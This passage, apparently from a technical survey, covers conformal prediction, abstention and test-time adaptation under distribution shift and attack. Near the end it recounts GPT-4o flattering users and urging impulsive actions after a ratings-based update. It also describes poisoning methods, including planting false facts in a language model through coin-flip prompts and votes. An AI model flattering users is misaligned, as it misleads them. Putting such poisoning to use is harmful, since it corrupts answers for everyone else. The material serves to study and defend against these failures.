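If the true answer arrives after every prediction, the operator can keep adjusting the threshold. Adaptive conformal inference, which Lee credits to Gibbs and Candès (2021), does this by changing the miss rate that sets it. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate in use in round $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ equal to 1 if the set misses the truth and 0 otherwise. Then

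$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it slightly.

Adding up the changes over $T$ rounds cancels everything on the left except the first and last terms:

$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma\left(T\alpha - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t\right).$$

The rate in use can't drift far. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every answer and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and has to miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. No step is larger than $\gamma$, so $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. With a step size of 0.01, a starting rate of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds,

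$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| = \frac{|\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{0.9 + 0.01}{0.01 \times 10{,}000} \approx 0.009.$$

For a target of 90%, coverage is therefore between about 89.1% and 90.9%, even if an adversary picks every input and outcome. The bound on the gap between actual and target coverage shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, much faster than calibration error in the forecasting game, because the rule controls only one frequency. But after 500 rounds the bound is still 18 percentage points. A larger step size would tighten it but make the sets change size more abruptly.

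The rule can also meet its target with useless sets. Suppose an attacker scrambles the inputs so badly that a set contains the correct answer only if it includes every possible answer. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. After about a dozen misses, $\alpha_t$ is close to zero, and the rule then produces about nine sets that include every answer for each set that misses. Coverage approaches 90%, but nine sets in ten rule nothing out. The tenth can mislead, because a model that was confident and accurate on the old data may give a single wrong answer.

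Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the COVID-19 study. Adaptive inference raised coverage by 47.5 percentage points for shipping conditions, 60.0 for payment terms and 71.8 for sales group. But the sets for sales group grew to between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible answers, leaving a clerk at least 300 options to choose from. Lee considers only the shipping conditions model usable with adaptive inference. Its sets contained about 30% of the 45 possible answers.

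### Widening the sets in advance

If labels won't arrive in time, an operator can enlarge the prediction sets in advance, by an amount that depends on the size of the shift or attack they want to withstand.

One approach limits how far each score can move. If no change to an input can raise the true answer's score by more than $\eta$, adding $\eta$ to the threshold keeps the true answer in every set that would have contained it without the change. This also protects against a deliberate attacker, because the limit covers the worst possible change. For the plant app, an $\eta$ of 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75, so the sets include every plant with a probability of at least 0.25. An $\eta$ of 0.30 raises it to 1, so every set includes every plant. The earlier attacks on image classifiers moved confidence by much more than 0.30 on average, so an ordinary network would probably need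 adversarial training or a certificate to make this protection useful.

Another approach assumes that at most a share $\rho$ of cases change, but lets those cases change in any way. The operator aims for coverage of $1 - \alpha + \rho$ on the old data, and by the total variation bound, coverage on the new data is then at least $1 - \alpha$. With a 90% target, this works only if $\rho$ is below 10%. The shop's new return policy affected 20% of messages, so the shop would have needed 110% coverage on the old data, which is impossible. The approach also doesn't help against an attacker who slightly alters every input, because $\rho$ could then be 1.

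Long and colleagues combined the two allowances and tested them on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photos with added corruptions. They used 1,000 clean images to set the threshold for 90% coverage, then tested on 49,000 images with noise, motion blur or fog at five levels of severity. Without a correction, the sets missed the 90% target at every level. For noise, average coverage fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the most severe. The table shows the results for the mildest motion blur over 200 random calibration samples.

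| Correction | Average coverage | Calibration samples that reach 90% | Median answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| $\eta = 0.002$, $\rho = 0.02$ | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 |
| The same, plus an allowance for unlucky samples | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 |

The allowance for unlucky samples barely enlarged the prediction sets on clean images, but here it nearly tripled their size. Even so, the most conservative method in the table met its coverage guarantee only at the two mildest levels of corruption.

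This test was also easier than real deployment. Long and colleagues chose $\eta$ and $\rho$ so that the method in the second row would reach 90% at the mildest severity, but an operator preparing for an unknown shift has no corrupted images to tune on. The results show little about deliberate attacks, because the corruptions were not designed to fool the model.

In a test on vehicle movements, the same researchers predicted where a vehicle would be in six seconds and drew a circle around that point. Thresholds set in Boston would have worked almost equally well in Singapore, because the prediction errors were nearly the same. But thresholds set on vehicles driving straight covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles. The corrections restored 90% coverage by enlarging the circle's radius from 20 metres to between 30 and 37. A circle that size could cover most of a junction, so it would be of little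 help in deciding whether to pull out.

### Coverage for the case in hand

Even if average coverage on the new data is 90%, coverage for some kinds of case may be much lower. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing about the rest. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage by including the correct answer only for the people it has memorised. The paper notes that no method can guarantee coverage for every possible input from a finite sample without strong assumptions or extremely large sets.

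Their own method aims for better coverage where the model is weakest. It makes no assumption about the type of shift, but it needs a labelled sample of the new data. The operator splits that sample in two and uses the first part to train an audit model, which estimates the probability that the old model's answer is right. For a yes-or-no question, this estimate replaces the old model's confidence. If the old model is 99% sure of a tumour but the audit model expects it to be right only 60% of the time, the new probabilities are 0.6 for a tumour and 0.4 for normal tissue. The second part of the sample sets the threshold in the usual way. Because that part comes from the new data, exchangeability holds again, which restores the average coverage guarantee.

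Zhou and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They trained a tumour classifier on images from one hospital and applied it to a mixture of 90% images from that hospital and 10% from another. With between 200 and 2,000 labelled images from the mixture, even ordinary split conformal prediction reached 90% coverage on average, but it fell well short on the images where the classifier was unreliable. The audit model raised coverage on those images while keeping the sets about the same size. Retraining the classifier on the new labels produced larger sets that did not distinguish well between easy and hard images.

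A second version of the method comes with a guarantee for the unreliable cases as a group, but it is weak when the group is small. Let $g$ be the group's share of all cases and $m$ the share of all cases that the audit model puts on the wrong side of the line between reliable and unreliable. Coverage within the group is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{(1+\alpha)\,m}{g}.$$

If 10% of cases are unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, a 90% coverage target guarantees only 68% for the unreliable cases.

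## When does abstaining keep a system reliable?

A prediction set with 300 possible answers is little better than no answer. The system could instead abstain, declining the case and passing it to a person or another system. Abstaining keeps the remaining answers reliable only if the system declines the cases it is likely to get wrong. The score used to pick those cases can also fail after a distribution shift.

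### Thresholded confidence

The usual method, selective classification, sets a threshold on the model's confidence. The system answers cases above the threshold and declines the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it answers.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of cases. If its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the system could answer 80% of cases without an error. If it answered a larger share $c$ of cases, its best possible accuracy would be $0.8/c$, or about 89% when it answers 90% of them. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace the gap between this ideal and a real system's accuracy to randomness in the labels, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift.

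Randomness in the labels can widen the gap considerably. For Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, the gap averaged over all levels of coverage was 0.107 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. It ranged from 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions to 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

Temperature scaling barely helps, because it hardly changes the ranking of cases by confidence. With two possible answers whose raw scores differ by $\Delta$, the model's confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$. A larger $\Delta$ gives a higher confidence at every temperature $T$, so a system that answers the top 70% of cases answers the same ones as before. With three or more answers, two cases can swap places, but only for particular patterns of lower-ranked scores. In tests on image and language data, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained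 networks reduced the gap because it changed the ranking.

Rabanser and Papernot also found that the gap widened under shift, both when they corrupted test images more severely and when a tumour classifier judged tissue images from a new hospital in the Camelyon17 dataset. They did not try temperature scaling on the hospital images, but it could not have improved the choice of which cases to abstain on, because with only two classes, tumour and no tumour, it does not change how cases rank by confidence.

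An operator can check the ranking by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. On the small images of CIFAR-100, such a model predicted an ordinary network's errors better than the network's own confidence did, but it had little advantage over the confidence of the averaged networks. The check needs labelled cases, so the operator would have to collect new ones after a shift.

### Deciding after seeing the new inputs

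An attacker can still find one confident error and repeat it even when the ranking is excellent, as the spammer could with the calibrated filter. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) showed how to limit the damage by looking at a batch of the new inputs, without their labels, before choosing which to decline.

In their model, PQ learning, $P$ is the distribution of the old inputs and $Q$ that of the new ones. The learner receives labelled cases from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$. The correct rule must be the same for both and belong to a known class, such as all straight-line boundaries, but $Q$ can otherwise be anything. With high probability, the learner must

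- give wrong answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $Q$, and
- decline at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $P$.

The learner can decline any number of inputs from $Q$. If every new photo shows a plant underwater, the plant app should decline them all. Abstention avoids the impossibility of learning under arbitrary shift because the learner does not have to answer where the old data are uninformative.

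The unlabelled inputs are essential. Suppose a machine part is faulty exactly when its width falls within one unknown interval, and all 1,000 labelled parts were sound. The faulty interval must then lie in a single gap between neighbouring labelled widths, counting the ranges beyond either end as gaps. A learner that always answers has no reason to call any part faulty, so it could be wrong about every part in a batch taken from that interval. A learner that sees the batch first can decline to classify parts in any gap that contains more than ten of them, and call the rest sound. Because the faulty interval fits inside one gap, this learner makes at most ten errors, whatever the batch contains. It also declines few ordinary parts, because more than ten of them rarely fall in the same gap.

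Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to other classes of rules with an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Search for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on every labelled case but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, counting only those not yet declined.
3. Decline every input on which the two disagree, then repeat step 2 until no such rule is left.

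Each repetition declines more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ repetitions. The correct rule agrees with the classifier on every labelled case, so if the classifier were still wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, step 2 could have picked the correct rule and the search would have continued. The algorithm never declines a labelled training case, so it declines few new inputs that resemble those cases.

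In small tests, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters. They then added capital letters to the new inputs, or many copies of letters the classifier had misclassified. A variant of the algorithm declined mostly the capitals and the copies.

The guarantee needs a lot of data. The bound depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For $d = 10$ and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, 10,000 labelled cases and 10,000 unlabelled inputs guarantee only an error rate below 57%, which is too high to be useful. With a million of each, the learner gives wrong answers on at most 6.8% of new inputs and declines at most 3.4% of ordinary ones. Some of this data requirement is unavoidable, because errors and abstentions together can shrink no faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$ with $n$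 labelled cases, whereas ordinary learning without a shift achieves about $d/n$.

The guarantee also weakens when the best rule in the class makes mistakes. If that rule is wrong on 1% of both old and new cases, no learner can guarantee a total below roughly 10%, ignoring constant factors.

PQ learning does not handle concept shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that learning from adversarially chosen inputs requires some relationship between the training and test labels. After the shop changed its policy, a PQ learner that received the same messages as before would have had no basis for abstaining and would have given the old answers.

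Later papers change the problem setup. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) assigns a fixed penalty to every abstention. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to systems that imitate a sequence of actions.

### Declining the whole batch

Rejectron's search for another rule can take impractically long, even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore relax the requirement. Their learner receives the same data but either declines the entire batch or returns a classifier whose error rate on the new inputs is, with high probability, at most $\varepsilon$. To rule out a learner that always declines, they require it to return a classifier with high probability when the old and new inputs have the same distribution.

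One of their methods compares the averages of the features, and of their squares and products up to some order, between the training inputs and the new ones. If any of these averages differ too much, the learner declines the batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and classifies the new inputs by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the averages already compared. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs must therefore nearly agree on the new ones. The method is efficient for several common classes of rules, but only if the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian.

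Accepting or declining a whole batch at once can be wasteful. If 5% of new photos show plants underwater, the learner may decline every photo, whereas a PQ learner could answer most of the other 95%.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) therefore came as a surprise. It proved that the two tasks are about equally hard computationally if the method has to work for every training distribution. Earlier work had shown how to turn a PQ learner into a whole-batch learner, and this paper showed how to do the reverse.

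If the whole-batch learner accepts, its classifier can answer every input, and if it declines, its decision still contains information about individual inputs. Suppose the learner uses $m$ inputs and we replace old inputs with new ones one at a time. The chance of acceptance starts high and ends low, so at least one replacement causes $1/m$ or more of the fall. That replacement gives a weak test of whether a single input is old or new. The algorithm uses such tests to divide the inputs into regions and runs the whole-batch learner again inside each. It stops when every region either passes, is almost all old inputs, or is almost all new inputs, and it declines only the regions that are almost all new.

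The equivalence also means that the known obstacles to PQ learning apply to the whole-batch task. Even for linear boundaries, an efficient method that works for every training distribution would also solve the long-standing problem of learning DNF formulas. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before the new batch arrives. An operator who can pay experts to label carefully chosen cases may therefore be better placed than one with a large fixed dataset.

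### Attackers among ordinary users

Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives. Goel and colleagues introduced a model of this situation. In each of $T$ rounds, the input is either drawn from a fixed distribution or chosen by an attacker. The learner answers or abstains without knowing which, then sees the true label. One fixed rule from a known class determines all the labels, including those of the attacker's inputs.

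Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only if the input was ordinary. Without the option to abstain, even a simple rule can be impossible to learn. Suppose a part is faulty when its width exceeds an unknown cutoff. An adversary can always submit a width halfway between the widest known sound part and the narrowest known faulty one, which forces the learner to guess every time.

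If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can do very well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, gave a method in November that makes at most

$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

wrong answers and, on average, at most two abstentions on ordinary inputs. For the cutoff, where $d = 1$, that is 48 wrong answers in a million rounds. While ordinary parts still have a meaningful chance of landing in the gap between known sound and known faulty widths, the learner answers, and every mistake shrinks its uncertainty by at least a quarter. Once that chance is tiny, the learner can abstain inside the gap at almost no cost.

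A learner that doesn't know the distribution must do much worse. The table shows the rates proved in 2026 for wrong answers and counted abstentions combined, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors and the dependence on $d$.

| Result | Class of rules | Errors | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and Goel, February, unavoidable | Some classes with $d = 1$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
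| Edelman and Goel, February, achievable | Straight-line boundaries in a plane | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Yu and Blanchard, February, achievable | Any class with finite $d$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 31,600 |
| Blanchard and colleagues, November, achievable | Any class with finite $d$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves the lower limit on errors with an attacker who divides the $T$ rounds into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks. Only one block, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs, and the attacker makes the others look just as plausible. Within a block, about one input in $\sqrt{T}$ has the answer "yes", and the learner can't tell which from earlier blocks. If the learner says "no", it is wrong with a probability of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. If it abstains, it makes an error when the input is ordinary, which has about the same probability. Either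 way, the learner makes about $\sqrt{T}$ errors over $T$ rounds.

A learner can give fewer wrong answers by abstaining on more ordinary inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove that for some classes, keeping wrong answers to about $T^{\alpha}$ over $T$ rounds requires about $T^{1-\alpha}$ abstentions on ordinary inputs. At that rate, a system limited to about 30 wrong answers in a million rounds has to abstain on about 30,000 ordinary inputs.

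The November result achieves this trade-off for every class with finite $d$, with essentially the same rates even when the learner never sees the labels of cases it declined, as often happens in practice. But it applies only when the attacker fixes all the injected inputs in advance. For attackers who react to the learner's behaviour, Blanchard and colleagues prove guarantees only for classes with extra structure, such as linear boundaries.

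*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) also allows attackers who react, and it no longer requires one rule to explain every label. For many classes, including linear boundaries, the learner can keep both kinds of error to about $T^{2/3}$. However, this bound counts only wrong answers beyond those of the best fixed rule. If the shop's new policy changes the right answer to 20% of messages halfway through the period, every fixed rule is wrong on at least 10% of all messages, and the guarantee allows the learner that many errors too.

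### Certifying a single answer

These guarantees all concern averages or totals. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) instead guarantees each answer. Its learner considers every rule in the class that fits all the training labels, and abstains on an input if those rules disagree about it. When they agree, the answer must be correct, because the true rule is one of them.

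The learner also reports a radius, which is the size of attack its answer can withstand. Suppose the widest known sound part measures 3 mm and the narrowest known faulty part measures 5 mm. The learner abstains on a 4 mm part. It labels a 7 mm part faulty with a radius of 2 mm, because the part's original width would still be above 5 mm if a saboteur had altered it by less than 2 mm. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can safely report a larger radius.

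This guarantee is stronger than the certificates for image classifiers, which guarantee that an attack won't change the answer but not that the answer is right. It also holds under any covariate shift, since it does not depend on how common each input is. But it requires the class to contain a perfect rule, which is a demanding assumption. The method may also be little use for a large neural network, because so many different networks fit the same training data that they would probably disagree about most new inputs, and the learner would nearly always abstain.

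*Learning reliably under adversarial attacks, distribution shifts and strategic agents* describes similar guarantees against poisoned training data and against users who change their features to get a better decision.

### What it costs to certify 90% precision

An operator with real data can make fewer assumptions by testing the answers directly. The gates studied by Priye and colleagues must prove from labelled cases that at least 90% of their answers are right. For $J$ separately tested groups, and a 5% chance that any certificate is wrong, a group with $E$ errors in $n$ answers passes if

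$$\sum_{i=0}^{E} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.1^{\,i}\; 0.9^{\,n-i} \le \frac{0.05}{J}.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 10%.

With one group and 179 answers, the gate passes if at most 11 are wrong. It would pass only 4.9% of the time if the true error rate were 10%, and 81% of the time if it were 5%. The next table shows how many answers each group needs for at least an 80% chance of passing.

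| Groups | True error rate | Highest error rate that passes | Answers per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.1% | 179 | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 5.8% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 50 | 9% | 9.2% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Going from one group to fifty multiplies the number of answers needed per group by only 2.5. The margin below 10% matters far more. Halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, and here it shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1. Improving the model or having it answer fewer cases may therefore be cheaper than collecting more labels.

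An operator can also merge groups so that each merged group has more data. In simulations, a planner given every group's true error rate raised the share of traffic with a certificate by 16 percentage points on average, compared with merging groups into units of similar size. A planner using estimated error rates gained only 0.5 points. Testing candidate mergers on separate data raised the average gain to 6 points, but the median gain was about 0.1.

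A certificate applies only to the distribution that the labelled sample came from, so it may no longer hold after a shift.

### Forcing a system to abstain

An attacker may be able to do harm without causing any wrong answers, by making the system abstain too often. For example, someone who sends a hospital's system 10,000 strange images a day could overwhelm the doctors who review the cases it declines.

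In the injection model, abstaining on an injected input carries no penalty. This assumption suits Blanchard and colleagues' example, in which a computer either guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early, or waits to find out. Waiting is no slower than running the program normally. The assumption suits a system with human reviewers much less well, because someone has to review each injected input the system abstains on.

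A PQ learner gives ordinary users some protection because it declines at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs like the training data, however many strange ones arrive with them. The protection is weaker if the attacker can see the ordinary inputs and choose which to replace. In that case, Goldwasser and colleagues limit wrongful abstentions only as a share of the whole batch. If the attacker replaced 95% of the batch, a limit of 3% would still let the learner decline 60% of the remaining ordinary inputs. The injection model has the same weakness, since a limit of about 1,000 wrongful abstentions in a million rounds could let the learner decline almost all the ordinary inputs if there were only 1,000 of them.

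Whole-batch testing offers the least protection. The learner doesn't have to accept a batch unless the old and new distributions match, so an attacker might get everyone's cases declined by adding a few odd inputs.

Attackers can also tamper with someone else's input. If an attacker can change the measured width of the 7 mm part by up to 1 mm, the learner still answers, but its radius can fall from 2 mm to 1 mm. A change of 2.5 mm could move the part into the gap and make the learner abstain. Balcan and colleagues define a "safely-reliable region" of inputs for which no attack up to a given size can reduce the radius below a chosen level. They prove that this region can be large for linear boundaries when the data are well behaved.

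Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could also misuse abstention by citing uncertainty as an excuse to avoid serving certain people. Even without such misuse, a system may abstain far more often for some groups than for others, particularly if its training data contained few examples from those groups. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning and recommend collecting more diverse training data instead, even if it costs more.

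## Is it safe to let a model keep learning from its users' inputs?

A system that declines unfamiliar cases does not get better at them. An operator can instead let the model keep learning after launch, either from the unlabelled inputs it receives or from users' ratings of its answers. This is cheap and can improve accuracy after a shift, but one user's behaviour can then change the answers everyone else gets.

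### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation means updating a deployed model from the unlabelled inputs it receives. Most methods work on the normalisation layers of a neural network, which rescale each feature before passing it on:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value for one input, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are numbers the network learned in training. An ordinary deployed model keeps the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of its training data. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear photos, and fog lowers the mean to 4. The fraction for a typical foggy photo is then −3, a value that later layers rarely received in training. The simplest adaptation recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of photos, which brings the typical fraction back to 0.

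Tent, a widely used method, also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the model more certain. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $j$ for input $i$, Tent reduces the average entropy over a batch of $B$ inputs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one answer gets all the probability, whether or not that answer is right. For a yes-or-no question with a raw score $s$ and a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the slope of the entropy $H$ is

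$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s\,p(1-p).$$

Reducing the entropy therefore raises $s$ if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. Either way, the model becomes more confident in the answer it already gives, regardless of the true label. The earlier satellite classifier was 88% confident on cloudy images but right on only 60% of them. A step of size 1 from its raw score of 2 would raise its confidence to 90%.

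Accuracy can still improve, because all inputs share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If the model is right about most foggy photos, a change that makes it more confident about those can also move its predictions on some uncertain ones towards the right answer. If it is wrong about most of them, the same process can spread its errors to other photos.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that all six methods they tried significantly improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted photos. A ResNet-50 got 47.8% of medium-severity images wrong with recalculated statistics alone, and 45.5% wrong with Tent. Adaptation can also help with changes of style. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, trained a classifier on photos, paintings and cartoons. Tent raised its accuracy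 on sketches from 71.1% to 78.3%.

### Poisoning the batch

With test-time adaptation, a malicious input can affect every answer in the batch, whereas in a model that never changes it affects only its own answer. Suppose an attacker submits 10 of the 200 photos in the foggy batch and gives them a feature value of 44 instead of 4. The mean moves only from 4 to 6, but the standard deviation rises from 2 to about 9, so after normalization the differences between the legitimate photos shrink by more than three-quarters. This makes the photos much harder for the later layers to distinguish. With Tent, the malicious photos also influence $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and those changes carry over to later batches.

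Wu and colleagues gave the first demonstration in January 2023. Their attacker knows the model's parameters, can see the other images in the batch, and creates malicious images with pixel values calculated to push a chosen victim's image towards a wrong label. On ImageNet-C, 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials against every method, without altering the victim's image. When the attacker used 20 malicious images to target the whole batch instead, the error rate on benign images rose from 47.8% to 79.0% for the method that only recalculates statistics.

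Few real attackers can see other users' images. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack that requires access to neither those images nor the model's outputs. The researchers designed poisoned images on a substitute model trained on similar data. Ten of these images lowered one adapting model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%, and none of the four defences they tried was effective. The danger depends on the method, though. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) found that attackers without access to other users' data had difficulty doing harm, especially when the system averaged its weights over time.

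Those attacks can also leave visible traces, such as a sudden surge in one label. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) showed how to avoid such traces. The attacker wants every image containing a chosen trigger, such as a small patch stuck on an object, to receive one particular label, while all other images keep their usual labels. The attacker has a copy of the original model, which may be public, but does not know the adaptation method or see anyone else's images.

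The attacker prepares by simulating the shared batch with their own images. In each round they add the trigger to some images, leave others unchanged, and adjust the pixels of the rest so that the triggered images get the target label. A second objective penalises any change in the predictions for the unchanged images. The two objectives conflicted in 99.9% of rounds. Adding them together cut the attack's success rate to 38% in one test, so Nguyen and Nguyen prioritised the attack objective and reached 91%.

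Between 67% and 97% of triggered images received the attacker's label across three datasets, five adaptation methods and two kinds of trigger, compared with less than 4% without an attack. The overall mix of predicted labels barely changed. The attack requires the attacker's images to be in the same batch as the victim's, so never mixing users in a batch would block it.

Separating users is harder when their devices share what they learn. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each phone adapts to its own data and sends the changes to a server, which averages them into a common model. Poisoned changes from one compromised phone can then affect phones that never share a batch with it.

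### What the defences recover

One defence replaces the mean of each feature with the median. A single malicious input can move the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the inputs are malicious. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MedBN* on ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images in a batch of 200. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 97.8% to 0.4%. Without an attack, the error rate was about 3 percentage points higher than with the mean.

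The median was much less effective against the 2026 attack, which still succeeded about 80% of the time. Nguyen and Nguyen think the defence works mainly by making the malicious pixels harder to calculate. They avoided that difficulty by calculating the pixels on the original model, which uses means. Park and colleagues' method also has a weakness, since it still uses an average to measure the spread of each feature. Using a median for the spread too gave a strong defence but substantially reduced accuracy.

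Screening out inputs with uncertain predictions before the model learns from them helps even less. The screen was designed for noisy images, but an attacker can make malicious images that get confident predictions. Park and colleagues found that when 20% of a batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the screen were malicious.

Averaging the model's weights over many updates reduces the influence of any one batch. This lowered the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%, but the rate rose again to about 41% when they blurred, cropped and flipped their malicious images. The averaging also slows the model's response to a genuine shift.

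In June 2026 Koziak and Guo tried a system that makes four randomly altered copies of each image, using operations such as blurring and adding noise. It discards whichever of the five versions agrees least with the others, combines the predictions for the rest, and lets the model adapt to the result. They tested it on PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, after an attacker had altered every test image.

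| Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.4% | 27.8% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Tent with the ensemble | 84.6% | 79.8% |

Ordinary JPEG compression gave most of the benefit without the roughly five times as much computation needed to run the model on five versions. The ensemble also lost more accuracy elsewhere, including about 5 percentage points on one part of OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects. Its protection collapsed when the attacker accounted for the random alterations.

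### Learning from ratings

A company can also learn from its users by asking them to rate answers. Unlike entropy, a rating brings in information from outside the model. But the rating measures whether the user liked the answer, which may have little to do with whether the answer was right.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how this can go wrong even without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Training had included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

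The update passed its automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

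The trial with users could not have corrected for the flaw in the ratings, because it relied partly on the same ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of another widely used chatbot, found several more biases in user ratings. Users often rated the final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so models trained to predict ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange pleasantries. The developers stopped using predicted ratings as a direct training reward and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

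Ratings can also reward harm that the user does not notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave favourable ratings to conversations that could disempower them, for example by weakening their judgement. But *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that feedback contains information that automated judges miss, and discarding ratings altogether would lose that information.

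### Planted ratings

The people who supply ratings may also be trying to change the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could teach a language model false facts using only prompts and votes. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and state either a truth or a chosen falsehood, then upvotes the falsehood and downvotes the truth. The coin flip is meant to make the model state the falsehood only some of the time. Users can't write the model's answers, so they can upvote the falsehood only if the model produces it, but an upvote would teach the model little if it always did.

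Hundreds of such votes were enough to make a 7-billion-parameter model repeat the falsehood in other contexts. The same method made it write insecure code and invent financial news. In a version where the attacker could insert training examples directly, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check of its abilities would have missed the attack.

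The planted examples made up 10% of the training data in that test, a far larger share than one person could contribute to a large company's ratings. Hillel and colleagues reply that the number of malicious examples may matter more than their share, citing earlier work on poisoned training data. If so, a large user base offers less protection than it seems.

Companies can avoid planted ratings on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as code that must pass a set of tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that an attacker who plants ratings has nothing to corrupt when a fixed rule computes the rewards. Most conversations can't be scored by such a rule.

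### Learning every night

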